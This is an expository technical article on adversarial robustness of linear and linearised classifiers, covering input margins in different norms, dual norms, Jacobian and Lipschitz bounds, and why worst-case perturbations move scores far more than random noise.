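# Input margin, output distance and the Jacobian in the adversarial robustness of linear and linearised classifiers

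## What are the input margin, the output distance and the Jacobian?

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list. The input is a vector, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the count of each word in an email. Most classifiers compute a number called a score (or logit) for each label, then predict the label with the highest score. Many neural networks also pass the scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. This preserves their order, so it does not affect the prediction. The inputs at which the two highest scores tie form the decision boundary.

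An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to carry it across that boundary. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the resulting inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They trained two small networks that labelled every handwritten digit in the training set correctly. Changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, were enough to make the same networks get every digit wrong. The security term for attacks of this kind on a finished system is evasion. NIST, the US standards agency, lists evasion among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning.

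Three quantities describe how a classifier responds to changes in its input. The input margin is how far an input can move before the classifier changes its label. The output distance is how far the scores move in response. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input, and it relates movement of the input to movement of the scores.

A classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two labels, A and B, can illustrate all three. Label A has the score 3x₁ and label B has the score 4x₂. The classifier is linear because each score is a weighted sum of the inputs (linear classifiers can also add a constant to each score). At the point (5, 2), the scores are 15 and 8, so it predicts A. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ = 4x₂.

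### Perturbations and the input margin

The classifier receives x + δ, where x is the input and δ is the perturbation. To say whether δ is small, we need a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a vector. Three common norms are the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. The perturbation (−1, 1) has size about 1.41 in ℓ2, 1 in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ1. In the plane, the perturbations of size at most ε fill a disc in ℓ2, a square in ℓ∞ and a diamond in ℓ1.

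The appropriate norm depends on what limits the attacker. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies ℓ∞ for images by the precision of the data. An image stored with 8 bits per pixel discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not change when every pixel changes by less than that. A spammer, by contrast, can alter only so many words before the message loses its meaning (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*). If each input records whether a word is present (1) or absent (0), the ℓ1 norm counts the altered words.

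The input margin is the distance, in a stated norm, from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted label. An attack can change the label of that input if its perturbation budget is larger than the margin, but not if it is smaller.

The margin of a linear classifier depends on the score gap and on how fast a perturbation can close it. The score gap is the predicted label's score minus the highest other score. In the example it equals 3x₁ − 4x₂, which is 15 − 8 = 7 at the point (5, 2). The weight vector is w = (3, −4), so a perturbation δ changes the gap by w·δ = 3δ₁ − 4δ₂. The largest change in the gap that a perturbation of size 1 can produce is the dual norm of w. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are dual to each other. For perturbations measured in ℓ∞, the dual norm is therefore the sum of the weights' absolute values, 3 + 4 = 7.

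| Norm limiting δ | Dual norm of (3, −4) | Input margin at (5, 2) | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 1.4 | (4.16, 3.12) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 1 | (4, 3) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 1.75 | (5, 3.75) |

Each margin in the table is the score gap of 7 divided by the dual norm. The same point has three different margins, so a margin means little without its norm.

The input margin is the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. The signed margin equals the input margin when the prediction is correct and its negative when the prediction is wrong. If the true label of (5, 2) is A, the signed ℓ2 margin is 1.4; if it is B, the signed margin is −1.4. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992) used the signed form for two classes in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*. With three or more labels, a negative signed margin needs careful interpretation, because the nearest point with a different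 label may have another wrong label.

The adversarial error at ε measures robustness over a set of points. It is the fraction of points that the classifier gets wrong after the worst perturbation of size at most ε. If ties count as errors, it equals the fraction of points whose signed margin is at most ε, also called the margin loss at ε. For example, if three points have signed margins of 1.4, 0.3 and −0.2, the adversarial error at 0.5 is two thirds.

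Computing the exact margin is generally impractical for deep networks. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, describe it as intractable and put the practical limit of exact verification methods at about 100,000 activations (the outputs of a network's individual units). Researchers can instead bound the margin from above and below. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the nearest input with a different label can be no farther away than the one the attack found. A proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label gives a lower bound, or certificate.

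### Output distance and the Jacobian

The output distance is how far the vector of scores moves when the input changes from x to x + δ. It equals ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, where f(x) is the vector of scores at x. In the example, the perturbation (−1, 1) changes the scores from (15, 8) to (12, 12). The difference is (−3, 4), so the Euclidean output distance is 5.

Whether the label changes depends on how far the scores move relative to each other, so a large output distance can leave it unchanged. For example, the perturbation (4, 3) raises both scores by 12, an output distance of about 17, but leaves the gap at exactly 7. A small output distance can change the label only if the scores were already close together.

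The Jacobian has one row for each score and one column for each input coordinate. Each entry is the rate at which the row's score changes as the column's coordinate changes. For a linear classifier, the Jacobian is the weight matrix, which is the same at every point. In the example, its rows are (3, 0) and (0, 4). For a nonlinear classifier, the Jacobian varies from point to point. If A's score were x₁² instead of 3x₁, the first entry would be 2x₁, which is 10 at x₁ = 5 and 2 at x₁ = 1.

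Two norms each summarise this matrix as a single number. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector in Euclidean length. In the example it is 4, which a perturbation reaches by changing only x₂. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(9 + 16) = 5. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, and for a matrix with ten rows it can be up to √10 (about 3.2) times as large. The spectral norm limits output distance, but the Frobenius norm is easier to work with, so *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) uses the Frobenius norm instead during training.

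The Jacobian describes a classifier at one point, while a Lipschitz constant covers a whole region. The constant is an upper limit on the ratio of output distance to input distance for every pair of points in the region. The linear example has the Lipschitz constant 4 everywhere. With x₁² as A's score, the smallest constant that holds for all x₁ between 0 and 5 is 10, even though near x₁ = 0 the classifier never stretches distances by more than a factor of 4. A Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee for the whole region, but the steepest place in it sets the constant's value. Computing the smallest valid constant for a deep network is NP-hard, as Ngnawé and colleagues note, so in practice people use looser limits.

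### Why a large score gap need not mean a large margin

The input margin is a distance in input space, which has one dimension per pixel or word. Standard training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss computed from the scores, which are in output space, where there is one dimension per label. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the correct label's score rises relative to the others. Sokolić and colleagues point out that optimising the boundary at a network's output in this way does not necessarily produce a large margin at its input.

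The difference is easiest to see by rescaling. Multiplying both scores in the example by ten raises the score gap at (5, 2) from 7 to 70 and lowers the loss there, but the boundary is still the line 3x₁ = 4x₂ and the ℓ2 margin is still 1.4.

Even within a single nonlinear classifier, a point with a larger score gap can have a smaller margin. Suppose the score gap depends only on x₁, rises steadily from 0 at x₁ = 0 to 10 at x₁ = 1, and then falls steadily back to 0 at x₁ = 10, with the label changing at both ends. At x₁ = 1 the gap is 10 and the margin is 1. At x₁ = 5.5 the gap is only 5, but the margin is 4.5. The first point has twice the score gap but is far more vulnerable, because the gap shrinks quickly as x₁ moves from 1 towards 0. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, make this objection to training methods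 that use the score gap as a stand-in for the margin.

Ngnawé and colleagues compared the input margin with the score gap in 32 image classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations. They estimated each ℓ∞ margin with an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They then compared how the two quantities ranked the test images, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 across the networks. Ignoring ties, this means the score gap put between 64% and a little over 92% of image pairs in the same order as the estimated margin.

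Thirty of the 32 networks reached at least 0.68, so in robustly trained networks the score gap is usually a decent guide to which inputs are fragile, although it does not give the size of the margin. The two exceptions, at 0.28 and 0.43, were both trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins directly, one of which was the method of Xu and colleagues. Two networks are too few to show that the training method was the cause, but they do show that a network can be robust even when its score gaps are a poor guide to which inputs are fragile.

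Ordinary training does act on the input margin in one setting. In their survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, Guo and Zhang (2021) cite proofs that gradient descent drives a linear network towards the largest possible margin when the classes are separable. Convergence can be as slow as 1/log(t) after t steps, which Guo and Zhang consider too slow to reach that margin in practice. Their survey also shows that researchers use the word "margin" without qualification for distances in input space, score gaps and distances inside a network.

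### From support vector machines to the Jacobian

Margins entered machine learning through a different problem from robustness, that of generalisation. The generalisation error is the difference between a classifier's error on the whole population and its error on the training set. A line in the plane that misclassifies 2% of the training points and 5% of the population has a generalisation error of 3 percentage points. (Boser and colleagues used the phrase for the error on new data itself.)

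Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, date to 1965 the idea of choosing, among all the linear boundaries that separate two classes, the one with the largest margin. In 1992 Boser and colleagues showed how to train such classifiers with curved boundaries as well. Cortes and Vapnik then extended the method to classes that no boundary separates without error, which led to the support vector machine. Research on attacks developed separately. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a linear spam filter. In a paper first published in 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to attack support vector machines and neural networks within a fixed distance of the original input. At the end of that year Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen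 wrong label. They also bounded a network's output distance by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions was enough to explain adversarial examples. Sokolić and colleagues joined the two lines of work in a 2016 paper, revised in 2017. They used the Jacobian to bound a deep network's input margin from below, and used that margin to bound the network's generalisation error.

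That connection raises several questions. How far can a perturbation of limited size move a linear classifier's scores, and why does the worst perturbation move them so much further than a random one of the same size? How much of the linear theory still holds when the Jacobian changes from point to point, and how close are estimates based on the Jacobian to the true margin? Why should a distance in input space limit generalisation error, and are the resulting bounds tight enough to explain why deep networks generalise? What does training for larger margins or smaller Jacobians achieve, and does it reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs?

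## How far can bounded noise move a linear classifier's output?

A linear classifier with two labels needs only one score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input coordinate and b is a constant. It predicts one label when f(x) is positive and the other when f(x) is negative. This single score is the difference between the two labels' separate scores, so its absolute value is the score gap. A perturbation δ changes it by

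f(x + δ) − f(x) = w·δ

The terms w·x and b cancel, so the change in output is w·δ, which depends only on the weights w and the perturbation δ. Noise is bounded when its size, in some norm, is at most ε. The largest change it can cause is then the maximum of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

### The largest change in the score

Hölder's inequality gives the limit. The ℓp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. As p grows, this approaches the ℓ∞ norm. For any two vectors,

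|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm of w is its dual norm, written ‖w‖∗. Noise of size ε can therefore move the score by at most ε‖w‖∗ in either direction.

The bound on the change in output, w·δ, can be checked directly for the three common norms. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each coordinate changes by at most ε, so coordinate i contributes at most ε|wᵢ| and the total is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ1 limit, the absolute changes to the coordinates sum to at most ε, so the total is at most ε times the largest absolute weight. Under an ℓ2 limit, w·δ equals ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ, which is at most 1, so the total is at most ε‖w‖₂.

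Some perturbation always reaches the limit. In the Purdue University lecture notes *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, Chan (2020) derives the perturbation that lowers the score most under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. For ℓ2 it is −εw/‖w‖₂, which points directly against the weights. For ℓ∞ it is −ε·sign(w), which moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. For ℓ1, the attacker changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, by the full ε.

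*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a paper on attacking neural networks, gives a general formula in which the size of the change to coordinate i is proportional to |wᵢ| raised to the power q − 1. With q = 2, the change is proportional to the weight. With q = 1, the case of an ℓ∞ limit, all coordinates with nonzero weights change by the same magnitude. As q grows, the limit approaches ℓ1 and the change concentrates on the coordinate with the largest weight.

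Since the limit is attainable, ε‖w‖∗ is the largest possible drop in the score. Reversing the perturbation that causes this drop raises the score by the same amount, and scaling it down produces every change in between. Noise of size at most ε can therefore produce exactly the scores from f(x) − ε‖w‖∗ to f(x) + ε‖w‖∗.

### From the largest change to the input margin

To reach the decision boundary, a perturbation must bring the score to zero, so w·δ must equal −f(x). By Hölder's inequality, this requires ‖δ‖ to be at least |f(x)|/‖w‖∗. The worst perturbation of exactly that size does bring the score to zero, so the input margin is

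d = |f(x)|/‖w‖∗

Chan (2020) derives the ℓ∞ margin this way in *Min-Distance Attacks* because the ℓ∞ norm is not differentiable, so the usual method of setting a derivative to zero fails. For ℓ2, the formula gives the perpendicular distance from a point to a plane.

At distance d the score is zero, which is a tie. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) counts a tie as a change of label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead lengthen their final perturbation by 2% to push the input across the boundary. The margin is the same under either convention, because points with the other label lie arbitrarily close to the boundary.

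For w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the score at x = (3, 4) is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The table shows the effect of the worst-case noise in each norm.

| Norm limiting δ | ‖w‖∗ | Worst perturbation of size 1 | Score afterwards | Input margin | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 15 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | (−1, −1) | 13 | 20/7 (about 2.86) | (1/7, 8/7) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | (0, −1) | 16 | 5 | (3, −1) |

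Each perturbation is the worst only in its own norm. Chan's remark that sign(w) is not the optimal direction of attack is true only for Euclidean length. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that reaches the boundary, (−20/7, −20/7), has a Euclidean length of 4.04, slightly more than the ℓ2 margin of 4. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches it, (−2.4, −3.2), changes one coordinate by 3.2, more than the ℓ∞ margin of 2.86.

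An attacker can also trade the size of the perturbation against its effect instead of fixing either one. Chan's ℓ2 version minimises ½‖δ‖₂² + λw·δ, where λ sets how much the attacker values a lower score. The solution, δ = −λw, again points directly against the weights, and λ = 0.8 moves the example exactly to the boundary. This approach does not work if the attacker minimises ‖δ‖₁ + λw·δ. Both terms then grow in proportion to δ, so the best choice is no perturbation when λ‖w‖∗ is below 1 and an infinitely large one when it is above 1. In the example, the switch happens at λ = 1/4.

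### The same change everywhere, but a different share of the score

The largest change, ε‖w‖∗, is the same at every input. Its importance depends on how much score there is to lose. Dividing the largest change by the score gives

ε‖w‖∗/|f(x)| = ε/d

So the worst noise removes a fraction ε/d of the score, where d is the margin. If ε equals d, the score becomes zero, and if ε is larger, the score changes sign and the label flips.

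Three inputs to the same classifier show the difference. ℓ2 noise of size 1 can lower the score by 5 at each of them.

| Input | Score | ℓ2 margin | Lowest score after noise of size 1 | Share of score removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 20 | 4 | 15 | 25% |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| (1.2, 1.1) | 3 | 0.6 | −2 | 167% |

The noise cannot change the label at (3, 4), but it can bring (2, 1) to a tie and give (1.2, 1.1) the other label. We can therefore tell whether a given prediction is robust from its margin, but not from the fact that noise can move the output by 5.

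We can therefore compute a linear classifier's adversarial error from its ordinary scores, without running an attack. Let y be +1 or −1 according to the true label. The worst noise of size ε makes the classifier wrong (counting ties as errors) exactly when y·f(x) ≤ ε‖w‖∗. If all three inputs in the table have the positive label, the adversarial error is 0 at ε = 0.5, one third at ε = 0.6 and two thirds at ε = 1.

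Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to distinguish handwritten 4s from 5s, using 2,000 images, each scaled to a Euclidean length of 1. It misclassified 7% of the test images. Its ℓ2 margin on the training images, averaged over correct and incorrect predictions, was about 0.08, while the average distance from a training image to the nearest training image of the other digit was 0.72. On average, moving an image a ninth of that distance was enough to change its predicted label, and the change to the image was hardly visible. Support vector machines maximise a different margin, the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary, at least when a boundary separates the classes perfectly.

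The formulas assume that every perturbation within the size limit is possible, but real inputs often have a limited range. Pixel brightness and word counts, for example, cannot be negative. If the same is true of the inputs in the worked example, the attacker cannot reach (3, −1). The attacker can lower x₂ from 4 to 0, which removes 16 from the score, and must then lower x₁ by 4/3 to remove the remaining 4, for a total ℓ1 change of 5.33 instead of 5. With such restrictions, ε‖w‖∗ is still an upper limit on the change in the score and |f(x)|/‖w‖∗ is still a lower limit on the margin, but neither is necessarily exact.

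### Comparing margins in different norms

No coordinate of δ can exceed its Euclidean length, and with n coordinates that length is at most √n times the largest of them. As Fawzi and colleagues note, this gives

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n‖δ‖∞

The ℓ2 margin therefore lies between the ℓ∞ margin and √n times the ℓ∞ margin. In the example that range is 2.86 to 4.04, and the actual value of 4 is near the top because the two weights are similar in size. The range is much wider for images. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs, and √784 is 28, so an ℓ2 margin of 2.8 is compatible with any ℓ∞ margin from 0.1 to 2.8.

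This matters when researchers use examples to argue for one norm over another. Goodfellow pointed out that an ℓ2 radius of 3.96 around a handwritten digit can include both a natural 3 and a natural 7. An ℓ∞ radius of 3.96/28, or about 0.14, prevented the same changes of class. Fawzi and colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair to ℓ2. The ℓ∞ region lies entirely inside the ℓ2 region and fills only a tiny part of its volume, so it naturally contains fewer images that change class. They calculated that the ℓ∞ radius would have to be about 0.3 for the two regions to have equal volume.

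They nevertheless thought ℓ∞ was probably the better choice for handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but it can be the worse choice for other images. They constructed pale grey pictures of a basketball, a football and an umbrella in which no pixel differed by as much as 0.11 between any two pictures. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.11, all three would count as small perturbations of each other, while an ℓ2 limit with the same volume would separate the basketball from the other two. They concluded that the right norm depends on the application, and these examples support that conclusion well.

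### Rescaling the weights

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number c leaves the margin unchanged, as noted earlier, because c cancels:

|c·f(x)|/‖cw‖∗ = |f(x)|/‖w‖∗

With c = 10, ℓ2 noise of size 1 lowers the score at (3, 4) from 200 to 150, instead of from 20 to 15. The drop is ten times as large, but it is still a quarter of the score. Comparing how far noise moves two classifiers' outputs therefore shows which is more robust only if their scores are on a common scale.

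It is convenient to scale the classifier so that the dual norm of its weights is 1. Dividing the example's weights and bias by 5 gives w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. The score at (3, 4) is then 4, which equals the ℓ2 margin. For ℓ∞ margins, the divisor would be 7.

Scaling the weights leaves the decision boundary unchanged only if the bias is scaled by the same factor. Doubling w to (6, 8) while leaving b at −5 moves the boundary and increases the ℓ2 margin at the point (3, 4) from 20/5 = 4 to 45/10 = 4.5. Shrinking the weights always makes the output less sensitive to input noise, but it does not by itself make predictions more robust.

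### More than two labels

With several labels, the weight matrix W has one row per label, and label k has the score f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k. Suppose the classifier predicts label y. Its lead over a rival label j is f_y(x) − f_j(x), which is also a linear function of x, with weights w_y − w_j. The two-label formula therefore gives the distance to a tie with j. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtain the margin by taking the smallest of these distances:

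d = min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x))/‖w_y − w_j‖∗

The formula is exact because any perturbation smaller than all of these distances leaves y with the highest score, while some perturbation equal in size to the smallest distance makes the nearest competing label tie with y. No label can score higher than y at that point, because it would have had to tie with y at a shorter distance. The inputs that receive label y form a region with flat sides, and the margin is the distance to the nearest side.

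The nearest rival need not be the runner-up, meaning the label with the second-highest score. Suppose there is one input, x₁, and three labels:

- A has the score x₁.
- B has the score 0.9x₁.
- C has the score −x₁ + 1.5.

At x₁ = 1 the scores are 1, 0.9 and 0.5, so the classifier predicts A and the runner-up is B. A leads B by only 0.1, but their weights also differ by only 0.1, so the distance to a tie is 1. A leads C by 0.5, but their weights differ by 2, so they tie at a distance of only 0.25, when x₁ falls to 0.75, and C wins below that point. The gap between the top two scores at x₁ = 1 is A's lead over B, which the classifier never predicts because B scores below A whenever x₁ is positive and below C whenever x₁ is zero or negative.

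An attacker who wants a particular label can therefore face a harder task than one who wants any wrong label. Chan calls these attacks targeted and untargeted. The target label has to score higher than every other label, not just the current one, so the distance to a tie between y and the target is only a lower limit on the perturbation needed. In the example, no perturbation of any size produces B.

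Ngnawé and colleagues give a condition that rules out this mismatch. If ‖w_y − w_j‖∗ is the same for every pair of labels, the margin is the score gap divided by a constant, and the runner-up label always has the nearest decision boundary. They apply this to the last layer of a neural network, which is a linear classifier on the features that earlier layers compute. The condition makes the score gap proportional to the margin in feature space, but not necessarily to the margin in input space.

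### Lower bounds from the whole weight matrix

Finding the exact margin of a linear classifier takes one division per rival, so there is little need to approximate it. Simpler bounds are still useful because they extend to nonlinear classifiers, where the Jacobian takes the place of W. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than the score gap divided by √2 times the classifier's Lipschitz constant can change the label. For a linear classifier, the smallest valid Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, or ‖W‖₂, so

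d ≥ (score gap)/(√2‖W‖₂)

The √2 comes from the smallest change to the score vector that makes two scores tie. If the leading score is ahead by g, that change lowers it by g/2 and raises the other by g/2, so the score vector moves by √(g²/4 + g²/4) = g/√2. A perturbation of size s moves the score vector by at most s‖W‖₂, so s must be at least g/(√2‖W‖₂) to produce a tie. The runner-up has the smallest g, so it sets the bound.

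Replacing the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm gives a bound that is easier to compute but no tighter. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) derive it from the multiclass formula in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*. The squared length of w_y − w_j is at most twice the sum of the two rows' squared lengths, and that sum is at most the squared Frobenius norm of the whole matrix. Their result is approximate for a neural network but holds exactly for a linear classifier.

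For example, a linear classifier with three labels, weight rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and no constants gives scores of 2, 1 and −2 at x = (1, 1). The first label leads the second by 1, and the difference between their rows is (2, −1), which has length √5, so the distance to a tie is 1/√5, or 0.447. The first label leads the third by 4, and the difference between their rows has length √10, so the distance to a tie is 4/√10, or 1.265. The weight matrix has spectral norm 2.303 and Frobenius norm √7, or 2.646.

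| Quantity | Value at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| True ℓ2 margin | 0.447 |
| Spectral-norm bound | 0.307 |
| Frobenius-norm bound | 0.267 |

The bound printed by Sokolić and colleagues multiplies the score gap by √2 instead of dividing by it. Their proof takes the length of √2 times a vector with entries 1 and −1 to be 1, when it is 2. In this example their formula gives 0.614, which is larger than the true margin and so cannot be a lower bound. Replacing √2 with 1/√2 gives the correct bound, 0.307, in agreement with Tsuzuku and colleagues.

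The correct spectral bound is smaller than the true margin here for two reasons. First, the shortest perturbation to the boundary, (−0.4, 0.2), changes the scores by (−0.8, 0.2, 0.2), an output distance of 0.849, although 0.707 would be enough for a tie if the scores could move freely. Second, W stretches this perturbation by a factor of 1.90, compared with a maximum of 2.30. A perturbation of the same size in the most stretched direction moves the scores further, by 1.03, but leaves the first label ahead.

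Both bounds can be much looser than this. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the scores at any given input by the same amount, so the margins stay the same, but the norms of W can become arbitrarily large. Subtracting the average row from every row removes this looseness and never weakens the bounds. In the example, it raises the spectral bound from 0.307 to 0.316 and the Frobenius bound from 0.267 to 0.274. The Frobenius norm also grows with the number of labels. If W has 1,000 orthogonal rows of length 1, the spectral bound equals the true margin, but the Frobenius bound is about 32 times smaller.

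Both bounds can also be loose because they combine the smallest score gap with a norm of the whole matrix, even when the small gap and the large weights belong to different rivals. With labels A, B and C above, the spectral bound at x₁ = 1 is 0.042, about a sixth of the true margin of 0.25. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid this in a second version of their result, which they used in their experiments. It divides each rival's gap by its own ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ and by a Lipschitz constant for the layers before the last. A linear classifier has no earlier layers, so that constant is 1 and the second version gives the exact margin.

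## Why does worst-case noise do more damage than random noise?

A perturbation δ changes the score of a linear classifier with weights w by w·δ, a sum with one term per input coordinate. Worst-case noise does more damage because all of its terms push the score in the same direction, whereas the terms for random noise vary in sign and mostly cancel.

Suppose a linear classifier has n weights, each equal to 1 or −1, and the noise changes each input coordinate by ε. If every change has the sign that raises the score, the score rises by εn. If a coin toss decides each sign, the average change in the score is zero and its standard deviation is ε√n, because the n independent terms each have variance ε² and their variances add. The worst case is therefore √n times as large as a typical random change. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels the ratio is 28, so at ε = 0.1 the worst noise moves the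 score by 78.4 and random noise moves it by about 2.8. The chance that random signs raise the score by even a quarter of the worst-case amount is about one in a trillion.

The worst ℓ∞ noise moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, while random signs move it by about ε‖w‖₂. The ratio of the first to the second is smaller when a few weights dominate. If only 100 of the 784 weights are nonzero, and those are equal in size, the ratio is 10. For noise of a fixed Euclidean length, the ratio is about √n regardless of the weights, because a random direction is spread over n perpendicular axes and only about 1/√n of its length lies along w.

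### How much random noise can a classifier tolerate?

Fawzi and colleagues (2015) expressed this by comparing two distances, each averaged over the data. For adversarial robustness, they used the classifier's ℓ2 margin. For robustness to random noise, they used the largest length at which noise in a random direction changes the label with no more than a chosen probability, such as 1%.

For a linear classifier, noise changes the label only if its component towards the boundary is at least as large as the margin. If the margin is r and the noise has length η, at most a fraction 2·exp(−nr²/2η²) of all directions in an n-dimensional input space can change the label. If we tolerate a label change in 1% of directions, the maximum length of random noise is at least 0.31√n·r. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that this maximum is at most 1.07√n·r. When n is large, the component is close to normally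 distributed, so the actual maximum is near √n·r/2.33.

They measured both distances for support vector machines with linear, quadratic and cubic boundaries, on the handwritten 4s and 5s described earlier and on photographs. Every image again had a Euclidean length of 1. The last column gives the ratio that the normal approximation predicts for a linear classifier.

| Task | Boundary | Average ℓ2 margin | Random noise tolerated (1%) | Ratio | √n/2.33 |
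|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 4 and 5 (n = 784) | Linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| | Quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 | 12 |
| | Cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 | 12 |
| Aeroplanes and cars (n = 3,072) | Linear | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 | 24 |
| | Quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 | 24 |
| | Cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 | 24 |

The agreement is good, given that the margins have only one or two significant figures. Random noise needs a norm nearly as large as the image's before it changes 1% of the linear classifiers' labels.

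Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar relation for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. They also showed that an attacker who is limited to m randomly chosen directions, but can pick the worst perturbation within them, needs a perturbation about √(n/m) times the margin. In tests on image networks, the average distance stayed within 10% of this prediction, even when m was 1% of n. With m that small, the attacker needs a perturbation ten times the margin, compared with about 400 times for fully random noise on large photographs. The proof requires flatter boundaries as m gets smaller, so these tests support the formula better for partly random noise than for fully random noise.

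### Are neural networks vulnerable because they are nearly linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity, rather than to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, as earlier explanations had. In a linear classifier whose n weights have average magnitude m, the worst ℓ∞ noise of size ε moves the score by εmn, so many imperceptible changes to the input can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave similarly because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train.

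Margins on real data shrink as inputs get larger only if scores grow more slowly than εmn. The formula does not guarantee this, because the score can grow with n too. For example, if the weights are all 1 or −1 and the score is 0.5n, the ℓ∞ margin is 0.5 for every n.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested their explanation with an attack that treats the network as linear. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the training loss at the input and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier with two labels, this is exactly the worst ℓ∞ perturbation. At ε = 0.25, it raised such a classifier's error on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, it caused an error of 89.4% in a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. Adding random noise of plus or minus ε to every pixel during training only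 reduced this error to 86.2%.

The mistakes also carried over between models, as the linear explanation predicts. When a linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an adversarial example made for the network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity assumption behind the linear explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within separate regions of input space, so the gradient changes only between regions. They computed every region crossed by the straight line from an image to the adversarial example made from it by the fast gradient method. The line crossed many regions, and in one comparison of normally trained networks, the adversarial direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many per unit of distance as a random direction. The gradient along the line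 differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average. They concluded that the linearity assumption is false.

This rules out the strong version of the explanation, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region. A weaker version remains possible, because the attack works as long as most of the small changes keep increasing the loss along the path between the two images. The change in the loss depends only on the gradient's component along the perturbation, and an error averaged over the whole gradient does not measure the error in that component separately.

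### Are classifiers too inflexible for the task?

Fawzi and colleagues offered a rival explanation in 2015, that the classifier is not flexible enough for the difficulty of the task. They supported it with an upper bound on the average margin of any linear classifier.

The limit is simplest when the classifier makes no errors and the two classes are equally common. The average margin is then ½w·(μ₁ − μ₂)/‖w‖₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the inputs in each class. This is at most half the distance between the class means. The full theorem assumes that all the data lie within a distance M of the origin and that |b| is at most M‖w‖₂, since otherwise every point would get the same label. If the classes have frequencies p₁ and p₂ and the error rate is R, then

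average margin ≤ ‖p₁μ₁ − p₂μ₂‖₂ + M(|p₁ − p₂| + 4R)

Their main example uses square images with n pixels. Each image in the first class has one vertical line, and each image in the second has one horizontal line. Line pixels have the value 1 and the others 0, except that every pixel is also raised by a small amount a in the first class and lowered by a in the second. The linear classifier

f(x) = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n − 1

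gives every vertical image the score √n·a and every horizontal image the score −√n·a. It makes no errors. Its weight vector has length 1, so its ℓ2 margin is √n·a, which is 0.1 for n = 4 and a = 0.05. Changing each pixel by only 0.05 brings the image to the boundary. The class means are 2√n·a apart, so the classifier reaches the theoretical limit, and no other error-free linear classifier has a larger average margin.

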